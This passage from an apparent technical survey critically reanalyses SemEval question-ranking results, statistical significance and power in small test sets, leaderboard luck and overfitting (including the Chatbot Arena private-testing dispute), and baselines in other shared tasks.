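Running a much simpler system on the same questions with the same scoring program can show whether the winners needed their complexity. González-Garduño and colleagues did this in 2018. Their small neural network takes in only 14 numbers for each pair of questions. It uses no grammatical analysis, knowledge graph or rank from Google. They concluded that it outperforms the best contest systems.

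### Fourteen distances

The researchers turn each question into three lists of numbers. The unigram list has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, 1 if the question contains the word and 0 if not. The trigram list does the same for sequences of three words or letters (the paper doesn't specify which). The third list is the average of the question's word vectors.

Five measures then compare the two questions' lists. Applied to three kinds of list, they give 14 numbers rather than 15, because the Jaccard index needs ones and zeros and the averaged word vectors don't have them. If one question has six different words, the other has eight, and they share four, the measures on the unigram lists are as follows, using the standard definitions of cosine and Jaccard.

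| Measure | What it amounts to on unigram lists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | shared words, divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts | 0.58 |
| Jaccard | shared words, divided by all the different words in the two questions | 0.40 |
| Manhattan | words that occur in only one of the questions | 6 |
| Euclidean | square root of the Manhattan distance | 2.45 |
| Bhattacharyya | minus the logarithm of the number of shared words | −1.39 |

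The paper prints two of these formulas differently. Its cosine is

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}+\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

with a plus sign where the standard formula multiplies the two roots. The printed version gives 0.76 in the example, and it has no upper limit: two identical four-word questions score 1, and two identical 16-word questions score 2. The printed Jaccard index divides the shared words by the length of the whole list, which is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the example would score 0.0004. These may be misprints. The researchers released their code, and anyone who wants to repeat the experiment should follow that and not the formulas. They also don't explain how they applied the Bhattacharyya distance to averaged word vectors, which usually contain negative numbers that its square root can't handle, or to pairs with nothing in common,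 for which its logarithm has no value.

The network's 14 inputs give it at most ten independent facts about a pair of questions. Five inputs compare the questions' words as lists of ones and zeros, and these depend on only three counts, the number of words in each question and the number they share. Another five depend on the same three counts for trigrams. The remaining four compare the word vectors.

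### The network and its second task

The model is a feed-forward network with two hidden layers and an output layer that classifies the candidate question as relevant or not. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output and applies a simple function to them. Training adjusts the weights.

The researchers also trained the network on a second, auxiliary task at the same time, a method called multi-task learning. Both tasks share the first hidden layer, but each has its own second hidden layer and output. Each training example, whether a pair of contest questions or a pair of texts from the auxiliary task, adjusts the shared layer and the layers for its own task. The shared layer therefore learns from both sets of examples how distances between texts relate to their labels, which can help when the main task has few examples.

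The researchers tried three auxiliary tasks: the contest's own comment-ranking subtask, natural language inference and the Fake News Challenge. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the Fake News Challenge, it is to decide whether an article's body agrees with a headline, disagrees with it, discusses it or is unrelated to it. The last two datasets are far larger than the contest's, with 433,000 and 49,000 training pairs, so the researchers took random samples of about the same size as the contest data.

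The network had 2,000 training pairs for the main task. These seem to be the first part of the organisers' 2016 training data, which had 1,999. Nakov and colleagues warn that the second part, another 670 pairs, is noisier because its instructions confused the annotators. Entrants in 2017 had 3,869 pairs in all, about twice as many as the network.

The researchers tuned the network with a grid search on the development data, varying the number of passes through the training data, the batch size, the learning rate, momentum and dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training). The values they list make 5,400 combinations, about seven times as many as Lin tried for BM25. Four of the five chosen values are the highest or lowest on their lists, so a wider search might have found better ones. The fifth, a dropout of 0.02, is not on its list and is probably a misprint for 0.2.

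For comparison, they built a more complex model around a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a running memory of what it has read. Three stacked BiLSTM layers encode each question. The model then joins the two encodings to the same 14 distances and feeds everything into the small network. It therefore has all the information the simple model has, plus the words of each question in order.

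### Scores on the two test sets

The table gives MAP for both models. The official winners scored 76.70 in 2016 and 47.22 in 2017, and Google's order scored 74.75 and 41.85.

| Auxiliary task | Small network, 2016 | Small network, 2017 | With BiLSTM, 2016 | With BiLSTM, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.21 | 47.12 | 73.42 | 46.85 |
| Comment ranking | 77.61 | 47.66 | 71.25 | 43.58 |
| Fake news | 76.83 | 47.33 | 71.70 | 48.15 |
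| Language inference | 77.06 | 48.00 | 75.22 | 48.56 |
| All three | 75.90 | 47.45 | – | – |

With no auxiliary task, the small network fell 0.49 points short of the 2016 winner and 0.10 short of the 2017 winner. It would have come second in both contests, but it beat Google and the winners on mean reciprocal rank in both years.

Adding comment ranking as an auxiliary task raised the small network's score by 1.40 points in 2016 and 0.54 in 2017, enough to pass both winners. Seven of the network's eight multi-task scores are above the official winner's, so the result does not depend much on the choice of auxiliary task. Using all three auxiliary tasks at once was no better than using one.

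In the 2016 results, the BiLSTM model did worse than the small network whatever the auxiliary task, and it beat Google's order only with language inference. In the 2017 results, it scored 48.15 with fake news and 48.56 with language inference, higher than any version of the small network. González-Garduño and colleagues write that they did not manage to outperform the small network with the BiLSTM, but this is true only of the 2016 results.

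The BiLSTM was much less stable, though. Its 2017 scores varied by five points depending on the auxiliary task, while the small network's varied by less than one. Someone choosing a system before seeing the test labels would have had good reason to prefer the small network.

The comparison may also be a little unfair to the BiLSTM. The researchers write that they tuned its parameters on the development data but reused the small network's dropout and training settings. Settings that suit a network with 14 inputs may not suit one that learns from whole sentences.

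### Which distances mattered

The researchers also trained the network on different subsets of its inputs and measured its MAP on the 2016 development data, where Google's order scores 71.3.

| Inputs | Question ranking only | With comment ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Unigrams | 72.20 | 73.37 |
| Trigrams | 72.80 | 72.00 |
| Word vectors | 67.00 | 65.39 |
| Unigrams and trigrams | 73.62 | 74.01 |
| Unigrams and word vectors | 62.06 | 70.68 |
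| Trigrams and word vectors | 66.00 | 72.25 |

Counting shared words was enough to beat Google on these questions. Word vectors lowered scores, by ten points when added to the unigram measures in the single-task network. The auxiliary task made little difference to the networks that used only unigrams and trigrams, but it recovered most of the loss when they also used word vectors. The extra examples may have mainly taught the network how to use the word vectors, or how to ignore them.

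In a second test, the researchers removed one distance at a time from the single-task network. The scores ranged from 65.55, without the Euclidean distance on trigrams, to 71.72, without the Bhattacharyya distance on word vectors. The paper doesn't give the full network's development score, so it is hard to say what any one distance contributes. All 14 scores are lower than the 72.20 the network got with the five unigram measures alone.

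Chance in training probably accounts for some of this. On trigram lists, the Euclidean distance is the square root of the Manhattan distance, so removing either one takes away no information. Yet the score was 65.55 without the Euclidean distance and 69.29 without the Manhattan distance. One form may be easier for a small network to use, but a gap of nearly four points is larger than most of the differences the paper discusses. The development set has only 50 questions, and the researchers report one score per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs.

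### Does the network outperform the best systems?

The claim holds against the official winners, as long as the network has an auxiliary task. It is weaker against the other systems already run on the same questions. Only the version with comment ranking beats the best unranked run of 2016, which scored 77.33. In 2017 KeLP's unranked run scored 49.00, higher than any score in the paper. The soft cosine alone scored 77.96 on the 2016 questions, though Charlet and Damnati designed it after that contest.

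The asterisks in the paper's results table mark statistically significant differences between multi-task and single-task training, most of them at the 1% level. Some of the marks are puzzling. For example, the 75.90 for all three auxiliary tasks has two asterisks as an improvement, although it is lower than the single-task 76.21. The researchers do not report any test of the network against the contest winners. The network led the winners by 0.91 points on 70 questions and 0.44 on 88, too little to count as a clear win without a test.

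The paper also gives the 2017 winner as UH-PRHLT, which won in 2016, but *SemEval-2017 Task 3* lists SimBow. The error matters because SimBow was itself a simple system. Without Google's rank, it scored 47.68, almost the same as the small network's 47.66 with comment ranking. The 2017 comparison is therefore mostly between two simple methods, and the best evidence that a simple system can match a complex one comes from 2016.

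Even there, the network and the winner differ in more than simplicity. The version of the network that beat UH-PRHLT's system had extra training data from the comment-ranking subtask, and nobody tested how much UH-PRHLT's system would gain from the same examples. The researchers also worked after the test labels were public, although they properly tuned on the development data.

The single-task result avoids the first of these problems. With 2,000 labelled pairs and 14 crude distances, the network came within half a point of UH-PRHLT's far more elaborate system, which shows that such a score did not require the complexity. It doesn't show that complexity never helps. KeLP's 49.00 suggests that it sometimes did, although KeLP also had more training data and Google's rank. To settle that, someone would have to retrain the complex systems with the same data and amount of tuning.

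### Later results on the same questions

Kunneman, Castro Ferreira and colleagues (2019) came closer to such an experiment in *Question Similarity in Community Question Answering*. They rebuilt several methods and ran them all on both test sets.

| Method | MAP, 2016 | MAP, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 73.33 | 44.98 |
| Soft cosine | 74.10 | 45.23 |
| Translation-based language model | 71.94 | 44.25 |
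| Tree kernels | 45.61 | 29.63 |
| First three combined | 75.48 | 46.74 |
| All four combined | 75.40 | 47.06 |

The translation-based model estimates how likely one question is as a rewording of the other. A logistic regression with just three inputs combines the first three methods, and the BM25 score had the largest weight. This combination would have come fifth in 2016 and third in 2017.

Adding tree kernels changed almost nothing, and Kunneman and colleagues concluded that they are not worth the computing time. But on their own, the rebuilt tree kernels did slightly worse than a random order in both years, while KeLP and ConvKN had come near the top with theirs. The rebuilt version used only the subject lines of the questions, so its failure is better evidence against that version than against tree kernels in general.

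Text cleaning made a bigger difference than the choice between good methods. On the development data, the soft cosine scored 60.66 on raw text and 72.75 after the researchers lowercased it and removed punctuation and very common words. That 12-point gain is larger than any run's lead over Google's order in either contest. Cleaning may also partly explain why the same formula scored 74.10 on the 2016 test here and 77.96 when Charlet and Damnati ran it.

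Two later studies tried BERT on these questions, but both report F1 instead of MAP. F1 scores the relevant-or-not labels and not the order of the candidates, so the results can't be compared directly with the contest rankings. *A Deep Learning Model of Multiple Knowledge Sources Integration* (Nguyen and Le, 2019) trained BERT on the 2016 data, alone and with hand-made features such as word overlap and question type. *tBERT* (Peinelt, Nguyen and Liakata, 2020) used the 2017 test set and added to BERT the output of a topic model, which infers a text's subjects from word patterns.

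| System | Scores from | F1, 2016 | F1, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official winner | Kunneman and colleagues | 66.4 | 42.4 |
| Regression on three scores | Kunneman and colleagues | 67.0 | 48.7 |
| KeLP's 2017 system | Peinelt and colleagues | – | 50.6 |
| BERT | Nguyen and Le | 70.0 | – |
| BERT with hand-made features | Nguyen and Le | 74.8 | – |
| BERT | Peinelt and colleagues | – | 47.3 |
| BERT with topics | Peinelt and colleagues | – | 52.4 |

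BERT alone beat the 2016 winner, but in 2017 it did worse than both KeLP and the regression on three metrics. F1 depends on the cutoff a system sets between relevant and irrelevant, and contest teams were trying to maximise MAP, so their F1 scores probably understate how well their systems could do. A pretrained language model did not make the older methods obsolete on this data. In both studies, adding the kind of information that the older systems relied on improved BERT by about five points.

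The amount of training data probably explains much of this. Both studies also used about 400,000 question pairs from Quora, on which the extra information added less than one point to BERT's score. Peinelt and colleagues also trained a BiLSTM on each dataset and compared it with a very simple method that checked only whether two questions had similar topics. The simple method scored higher on the SemEval questions (43.6 to 34.9), but the BiLSTM scored higher on Quora (81.3 to 73.6). When Nguyen and Le attached another neural network to BERT, the F1 score fell much more on the SemEval questions (from 70.0 to 28.1) than on Quora (from 84.2 to 76.7).

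BERT is a small model by current standards, and a modern one might well do better with only a few thousand examples. Newer research on finding related questions often uses other data. For example, *Beyond Static* (Ao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pretrained language model and tests its system on Stack Overflow questions.

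## What small test sets and repeated submissions can settle

The small network's best score in 2016 was 0.91 MAP points above the contest winner's, which was 1.95 points above the score of Google's order. All of these scores come from the same 70 questions, and another 70 from the same forum would have produced different scores and perhaps a different ranking of the systems. Statistical tests estimate how large a gap must be before it is unlikely to be luck.

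### Testing a difference query by query

The usual tool is a paired test. For each query, subtract the baseline's average precision from the new system's. If the mean of these differences is $\bar D$ and their standard deviation is *s*, then over *n* queries

$$t=\frac{\bar D}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, which measures how much the mean difference would typically vary from one set of *n* queries to another. Researchers usually call a difference significant if two equally good systems would show a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. With 70 queries, this requires a *t* of about 2 or more.

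The test is paired because some queries are hard for every system, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same approach for comparing language models. If two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, which helps as much as doubling the number of queries. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula in the paper gives a half.)

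The 2016 test set had 700 labelled pairs of questions, but each new question appeared in ten of them. The pairs are therefore not independent, and the sample size that matters is the 70 new questions. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, made the standard error look a third of its true size.

Differences in average precision rarely follow the bell curve that the *t*-test assumes, and researchers argued for decades about whether that matters. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, settled much of the argument by simulating new queries from statistical models of real TREC results, so they knew which differences were real. They computed more than 500 million p-values and recommended the *t*-test, because its rate of false alarms stayed at the chosen level even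 with small sets of queries. They advised researchers to stop using the Wilcoxon and sign tests, which ignore the exact size of the differences. The permutation test gave almost the same results as the *t*-test. It swaps the two systems' scores at random on each query and counts how often the gap is as large as the real one.

If a system's whole lead comes from one query, the paired *t* statistic is exactly 1, however large the gain on that query. The small network's 0.91-point lead over the 2016 winner is a total of 0.64 in average precision over the 70 queries (0.0091 × 70). A single query with one relevant candidate can produce a larger difference than that, because ranking the candidate first instead of third raises average precision on that query by 0.67.

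### Power and the smallest detectable difference

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A survey of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time.

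By convention, an experiment has enough power if it would detect the difference 80% of the time. The smallest true difference that meets this standard is

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\approx\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the per-query differences. A measured difference is significant at 1.96 standard errors, and the true difference must be another 0.84 above that for the measured one to clear the bar four times out of five. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, applies the same formula to each of its benchmarks. The smallest detectable difference between two models ranges from 0.008 to 0.087.

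The contest's results tables give only averages, so σ has to come from somewhere else. If it is 0.15, the standard error with 70 queries is 1.8 MAP points, a measured lead has to reach about 3.5 points to be significant, and the smallest detectable difference is 5.0 points. The smallest detectable difference is 4.5 points with the 88 queries of 2017, and still 3.3 points with the two test sets combined (158 queries).

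With the 70 queries in the 2016 test set, the chance of detecting a true lead of 0.91 points is about 8%. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,100 queries. With ten candidates per query, annotators would have to label about 21,000 pairs of questions.

This uncertainty also weakens the claim that a simple system matched a complex one. Under the same σ, the 95% confidence interval for the small network's lead over the winner runs from −2.6 to 4.4 points. The 2016 questions are good evidence that the network is not ten points worse than the winning system, but we can't conclude from them that the two are equally good.

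Low power also distorts significant results. If a system's true lead were 1 point, it would reach significance on a 70-query test only if luck pushed the measured lead to 3.5 points or more. Anyone who published only significant results would then overstate the gain at least threefold. Card and colleagues call this a type M (magnitude) error and say it partly explains why other sciences have had trouble replicating published findings.

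They also checked whether popular language benchmarks are large enough to detect the gains that researchers report on them. For each task in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, they estimated the smallest accuracy gain over the best existing system that a test could detect with 80% power. They compared that gain with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result.

| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain | Average reported gain |
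|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical reported gain was far too small to detect reliably. Most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that only about half of the reported improvements would have been significant, and that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power.

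### The best of many entries

A test of one system against one baseline assumes that the researcher chose the system before seeing its score. Contest winners violate this assumption because they are chosen partly by their scores. If many equally good systems enter, the luckiest will top the table.

Suppose all eleven teams in the 2016 question-ranking contest were truly as good as Google's order and no better. Each team's measured lead would then be pure luck, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The expected lead of the best team is

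$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\times\sqrt{1-r}\times m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the average of the highest of *k* random draws from a standard bell curve (1.59 for eleven), and *r* is the correlation between the teams' leads. The leads are correlated because every team's lead is its own score minus the same Google score. If Google happens to do badly on these 70 questions, all eleven teams look good. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, show that this correlation is one half even if the systems' own scores are independent. It is also one half if every pair of systems, Google included, is equally correlated.

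With σ at 0.15, the formula gives an expected lead by luck of 1.8 × 0.71 × 1.59, or about 2.0 points. The winner led Google by 1.95. The best of all 25 runs, including the contrastive ones, led by 2.58, and the best of 25 equally good runs would lead by about 2.5 through luck. The winning system may still have been better than Google's order, but its lead is about what one would expect if no entry were better. Nakov and colleagues call the best scores in all four subtasks significantly better than the baselines, but that looks doubtful for question ranking. A common safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of entries. With eleven entries, the winner would have needed a lead of about 5.1 points.

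The 2017 result is much stronger. If thirteen entries were all only as good as the baseline, the best of them would lead it by about 1.9 points by luck on 88 questions. SimBow led it by 5.37, which is also above the corrected threshold of 4.6 points. However, the gaps between the top three systems were less than 0.3 points each, too small to show whether SimBow's regression was better than the neural networks and tree kernels just behind it.

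### What these figures assume

The biggest assumption is σ, and the results change a good deal with it. This table uses the 70 queries of 2016.

| σ | Smallest detectable difference | Queries needed to detect 0.91 points | Best lead of eleven equal entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 950 | 1.3 |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 2,100 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 6.7 | 3,800 | 2.7 |

The value of σ also depends on which systems one compares. Two runs from the same team may rank the candidates identically for most questions, which makes σ small and lets a test detect a small gap. For the small network's lead over the winner to be significant on 70 queries, σ would have to be below 0.04. That seems unlikely for two systems built so differently, since the score on a question with one relevant candidate drops by 0.5 when that candidate slips from first place to second.

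The calculation for the best of eleven also treats every entry as equal to Google, but some clearly weren't, since the last team was 5.7 points behind. If only six of the eleven were as good as Google and the others had no chance of winning, the expected best lead would fall to 1.6 points. It would also fall if the entries resembled one another more than they resembled Google, because they would then tend to be lucky together. With a correlation of 0.75 between the leads, the expected best lead of eleven entries would be 1.4 points.

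This guesswork is unnecessary for the contest entries, because SemEval offers the correct labels and every team's submission for download. A researcher could compute each system's average precision on each of the 70 questions, take the actual standard deviation of the differences and run the paired test. To account for the number of entries, the researcher could draw many random samples of the 70 questions, rank all the systems on each sample and count how often the winner stays first. This method preserves any correlations between the systems. For the small network, the researcher would first have to rerun the code that González-Garduño and colleagues released.

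### Leaderboards with hundreds of entries

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, apply this kind of resampling to 14 benchmarks for language models. They draw random samples of the test items, rank all the models on each sample, and measure how much better the sample's top model does on it than on the full set. Rescaling this gap to account for the smaller sample gives an estimate of how much luck inflated the top score.

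The inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and was above 1 point on seven benchmarks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, picked the winner on the first half and scored it on the second. The winner's score on the first half was 2.38 points too high on average, and the correction cut that error to 0.73 points.

Xu and colleagues examined a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, in which two of 173 systems tied for the lead at 79.2%. They estimate that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues place 13 systems in a leading group that 500 tasks are too few to rank.

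Halving the inflation takes about four times as many test items, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method accounts only for chance in which tasks are in the test, and that it can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

Yang and Chen tested the gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. Only three of 394 gaps were significant, even before correction for the number of models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, reports that two-thirds of the neighbouring gaps in a public comparison were significant after correction. Neighbouring ranks are the hardest to tell apart, and a leaderboard can still separate the top models from those in the middle.

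Yang and Chen mainly study a harder problem, the entries that never appear on the leaderboard. A company may try many versions of a model privately and submit the best, and outsiders don't know how many it tried. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden versions it would take for a published lead to stop being significant. For one third-place model, the lead over the next model was no longer significant if its developers had tried as few as three versions. The number depends on how similar the versions are, because near-copies succeed and fail on the same questions, so choosing the best of them benefits less from luck. In their scenarios, 27 related versions inflate the best score as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

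### Luck in training

A paired test over queries compares one trained version of each system, so it doesn't measure how much a network's score varies between training runs. A neural network starts from random weights and is trained on examples in a random order, both set by a number called the random seed. Training the same network again with another seed gives a somewhat different system and a different score.

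Choosing the best seed also inflates a score through luck. Suppose a network's MAP varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A researcher who trains it five times and reports the best run would report a score about 0.9 points above the network's average, which is as large as the small network's lead over the 2016 winner. Since the small network is quick to train, researchers could train it several times and report the average and the spread, which would show whether its runs vary that much.

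Large language models have a similar source of luck, because they usually pick each word partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Miller calculates that asking every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half, if answers are either right or wrong and the questions are evenly spread from easy to hard. Repeated asking can't reduce the variance by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

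### Learning from the leaderboard

When a competition shows entrants their scores along the way, they can also use those scores to fit the test data. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant submits 100 sets of random answers. By luck, about half of the sets score above 50%. The entrant flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote over all 100 sets. The result will score about 60% on this test and about 50% on any other.

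Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, limits how often entrants can submit and holds back part of the test data for the final ranking. These measures protect the final ranking, but scores on the public leaderboard can still misstate how well systems perform. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a different rule for the public leaderboard. When a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin, the entrant sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old best score.

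An entrant under this rule learns something only by making a clear improvement. With a margin of one percentage point, an entrant can do that about 100 times at most. In the example above, only about five of the 100 random submissions would set a new record of any size, so the entrant couldn't tell which of the others had scored above 50%.

Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the leaderboard stays within a multiple of

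$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

for *k* submissions and *n* test items, whatever strategy the entrant uses. Under Kaggle's method the error can grow with the square root of *k*, which is far faster. The rule has a price, since an entrant who makes a real improvement smaller than the margin won't see it. It also depends on people not opening extra accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

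In practice, repeated submissions may cause less overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt also replayed the real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder's leaderboard did not differ significantly from Kaggle's own. Card and colleagues provide indirect evidence from models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. Accuracy gaps between models on the public development data had a correlation of 0.99 with the gaps on the hidden test data, even though researchers could use the public data as often as they liked. However, the correlation would be just as high if every model's score on the public data were inflated by the same amount, and one Kaggle competition is a small sample.

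SemEval's entrants saw no scores until the contest was over, so the risk of overfitting to the 2016 test set began when the organisers published its labels. The KeLP team then tuned its tree pruning on that test set, and the gain did not carry over to the 2017 contest.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In 2025, researchers and the operators of Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, disagreed publicly about how much private testing matters. Users of the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that the operators let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

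Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit of testing several versions of a model, but they give two inconsistent estimates, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. In a real experiment, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

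LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that the width determined the result. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. It added that any company could test privately under a policy it had published in March 2024. In a separate note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulation confuses luck in the winning score, which is a bias, with the real improvement a company may find by testing several different versions. It considers helping companies find better versions part of a benchmark's job.

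This last objection is a good one, and it applies to the 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model, which may be partly real. It doesn't apply to the 17-point gap between the identical copies, which is entirely due to luck and fairly ordinary in size. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, two identical models will differ by about 12 points on average.

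By the same arithmetic, the best of 27 identical models with that margin of error would score about 20 points too high. The operators' figure of 11 points is lower mainly because 3,000 votes per model give a smaller margin of error, so the two sides' estimates are closer than they first appear. An 11-point difference can still matter, since 17 points covered four places on the leaderboard. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, as several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own product.

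The operators' strongest point is that votes keep coming in after a model's release, and the earlier selection doesn't bias these new votes. They promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. But if the old votes still count, new ones only dilute the luck. A model released with a lucky score from 3,000 votes would keep about three fifths of its unearned margin after 2,000 more. A contest with a fixed set of 70 questions gets no new votes, so the winner's luck stays in the results table.

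Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, updated its policy in April 2026. Companies may still test several versions of a model under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. A model tested this way has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every result, including those for versions that companies drop. SemEval had already done this in 2016 with its contrastive runs.

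## How baselines fared in other shared tasks

In SemEval's question-ranking contest, the baseline, Google's order of results, beat five of the eleven teams in 2016 and three of the thirteen in 2017. In another contest, a program that gave the same answer every time beat every team, while in a third the winner finished more than 20 points above the baseline. These outcomes depend heavily on which baseline the organisers chose and how they scored the entries.

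### Baselines that were hard to beat

HatEval, a 2019 SemEval contest, covered hateful tweets against women or immigrants in English and Spanish. One subtask was to detect hateful tweets. The other also involved classifying whether they targeted one person or a group, and whether they were aggressive. The organisers ran two baselines. One gave every tweet the most common label. The other was a linear support vector machine with default software settings, trained on word counts that gave rare words more weight.

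| Ranking | Entries | Constant answer | Word-count classifier | Median entry | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, hateful or not (F1) | 69 | 0.367 | 0.451 | 0.450 | 0.651 |
| Spanish, hateful or not (F1) | 39 | 0.370 | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.730 |
| English, all three labels (exact match) | 39 | 0.580 | 0.308 | 0.312 | 0.570 |
| Spanish, all three labels (exact match) | 23 | 0.605 | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.705 |

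F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless tweets. Exact match is the share of tweets for which a system got all three labels right.

In the third row, no entry beat the constant answer. Of the 3,000 English test tweets, 1,740 were harmless, and a harmless tweet has "no" for all three labels, so a program that calls everything harmless gets exactly 58% of the tweets fully right. A real system gets one of those harmless tweets wrong whenever it raises a false alarm, and false alarms were common. In the simpler English subtask, the three best systems all mislabelled the same 569 tweets, and 507 of these were harmless tweets labelled hateful.

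The constant-answer baseline would still be useless to a moderator because it never finds a hateful tweet. The five best teams beat it on F1, with the third-placed team scoring 0.632 to its 0.421. The result is stronger evidence that exact match is a poor measure than that the systems are poor.

In three of the four rankings, the median team did almost exactly as well as the untuned word-count classifier. The winner of the simpler English subtask, like that baseline, was a support vector machine. Its input came from a ready-made Google network that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and it beat the neural networks in third to fifth place by more than 0.11.

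In the Touché contests, teams build systems to find arguments on controversial topics. Slides from Touché (2021) describe a collection of about 400,000 arguments from debate websites. The baseline was query likelihood, the word-matching formula from Lin's example, as implemented in the free search library Lucene. According to *Overview of Touché 2021* (2021), several of the 27 teams in the second year beat such baselines, unlike in the first year.

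Between the two years, the organisers released their relevance judgements for the first 50 topics. Many teams used these to train ranking systems and tune their settings. Katana, which came first on relevance in the task on comparative questions, used ensembles of decision trees as well as BERT. The learned systems probably did better in the second year partly because they had these judgements to train on. Tuning the Lucene formula on the same judgements would have shown how much of the gain came from tuning alone.

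BabyLM is a yearly contest in training language models on about as many words as a child hears, at most 100 million. Its organisers try to use the previous year's winner as the baseline. In 2025 this was GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. The organisers also trained a plain GPT-2, an older design from OpenAI. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports two scores, one for language tasks and one for how closely a model's behaviour matches people's, for example in which words take longer to read.

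| Track and score | Winner | Best GPT-BERT version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words, language tasks | 58.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| 100 million words, human-likeness | 20.4 | 26.5 | 17.1 |
| 10 million words, language tasks | 58.3 | 57.3 | 49.1 |
| 10 million words, human-likeness | 31.5 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

Both winners of the 100-million-word track beat the GPT-2 baseline by about three points but lost to the GPT-BERT baseline by 4.6 and 6.1 points. The organisers ran six versions of GPT-BERT, so the best version's results were partly luck, but five of the six beat the winner on each score.

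Entrants did better with 10 million words, where the best human-likeness score was far above any baseline's. In a new track, where a larger model could teach the small one, the winner beat the baseline by less than half a point on each score. The only entry in the track for text and images scored 26.7 on the image tasks, against 49.7 for the better baseline. No entry had beaten the image baselines in 2024 either.

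A very crude baseline can also reveal faults in the scoring. On one BabyLM test, a model is given pairs of sentences and should assign the higher probability to the grammatical one. *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM* (2025) describes a baseline that used only word frequencies and scored surprisingly well. Its success led the researchers to a flaw in the scoring program, which could give top marks to a system that gave both sentences the same probability.

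### A plain prompt against specialised entries

Organisers can now use a general language model as the baseline by giving it a short instruction. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting if the instruction contains no solved examples and one-shot prompting if it contains one.

A simple baseline tied for first on short-answer questions in a 2026 SemEval contest about everyday life in different countries. The contest asked, for example, what schoolchildren usually eat as a snack, and teams could not train on the questions (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026, *SemEval-2026 Task 7*). The organisers' baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a zero-shot prompt, averaged 59.5% across languages and regions, as did the best of the seven ranked teams. The other six scored between 24.5% and 55.1%.

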